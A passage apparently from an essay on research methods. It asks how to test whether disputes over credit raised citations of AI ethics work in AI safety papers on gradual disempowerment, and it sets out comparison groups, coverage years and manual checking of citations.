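A rise in R after January 2025 would not show that the dispute caused it. Researchers would need to compare papers on gradual disempowerment with safety papers on subjects where nobody has complained about credit, such as tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. If citations of ethics research rose at the same rate in both groups, the cause was probably something general, such as new funding or the shared interest in language models. If they rose only in the papers on gradual disempowerment, and the new citations were to people like Winner and Zuboff, the complaints would be a much better explanation.

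The data would have to include preprints and forum posts, because much of the argument takes place there. They would have to cover at least 2026 and 2027, because many papers that appeared in 2025 were complete before anyone could object to the January preprint. They would also have to cover many authors, because a few bibliographies can appear to show a trend where there is none. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, cited three works of AI ethics among 70 references, and adding one more would have raised that share from 4.3% to 5.6%.

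Someone would also have to read a sample of the citations, because in an automatic count even a disputed citation would be counted as a friendly connection between AI safety and AI ethics. For example, the pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" for a view that the paper's authors rejected.
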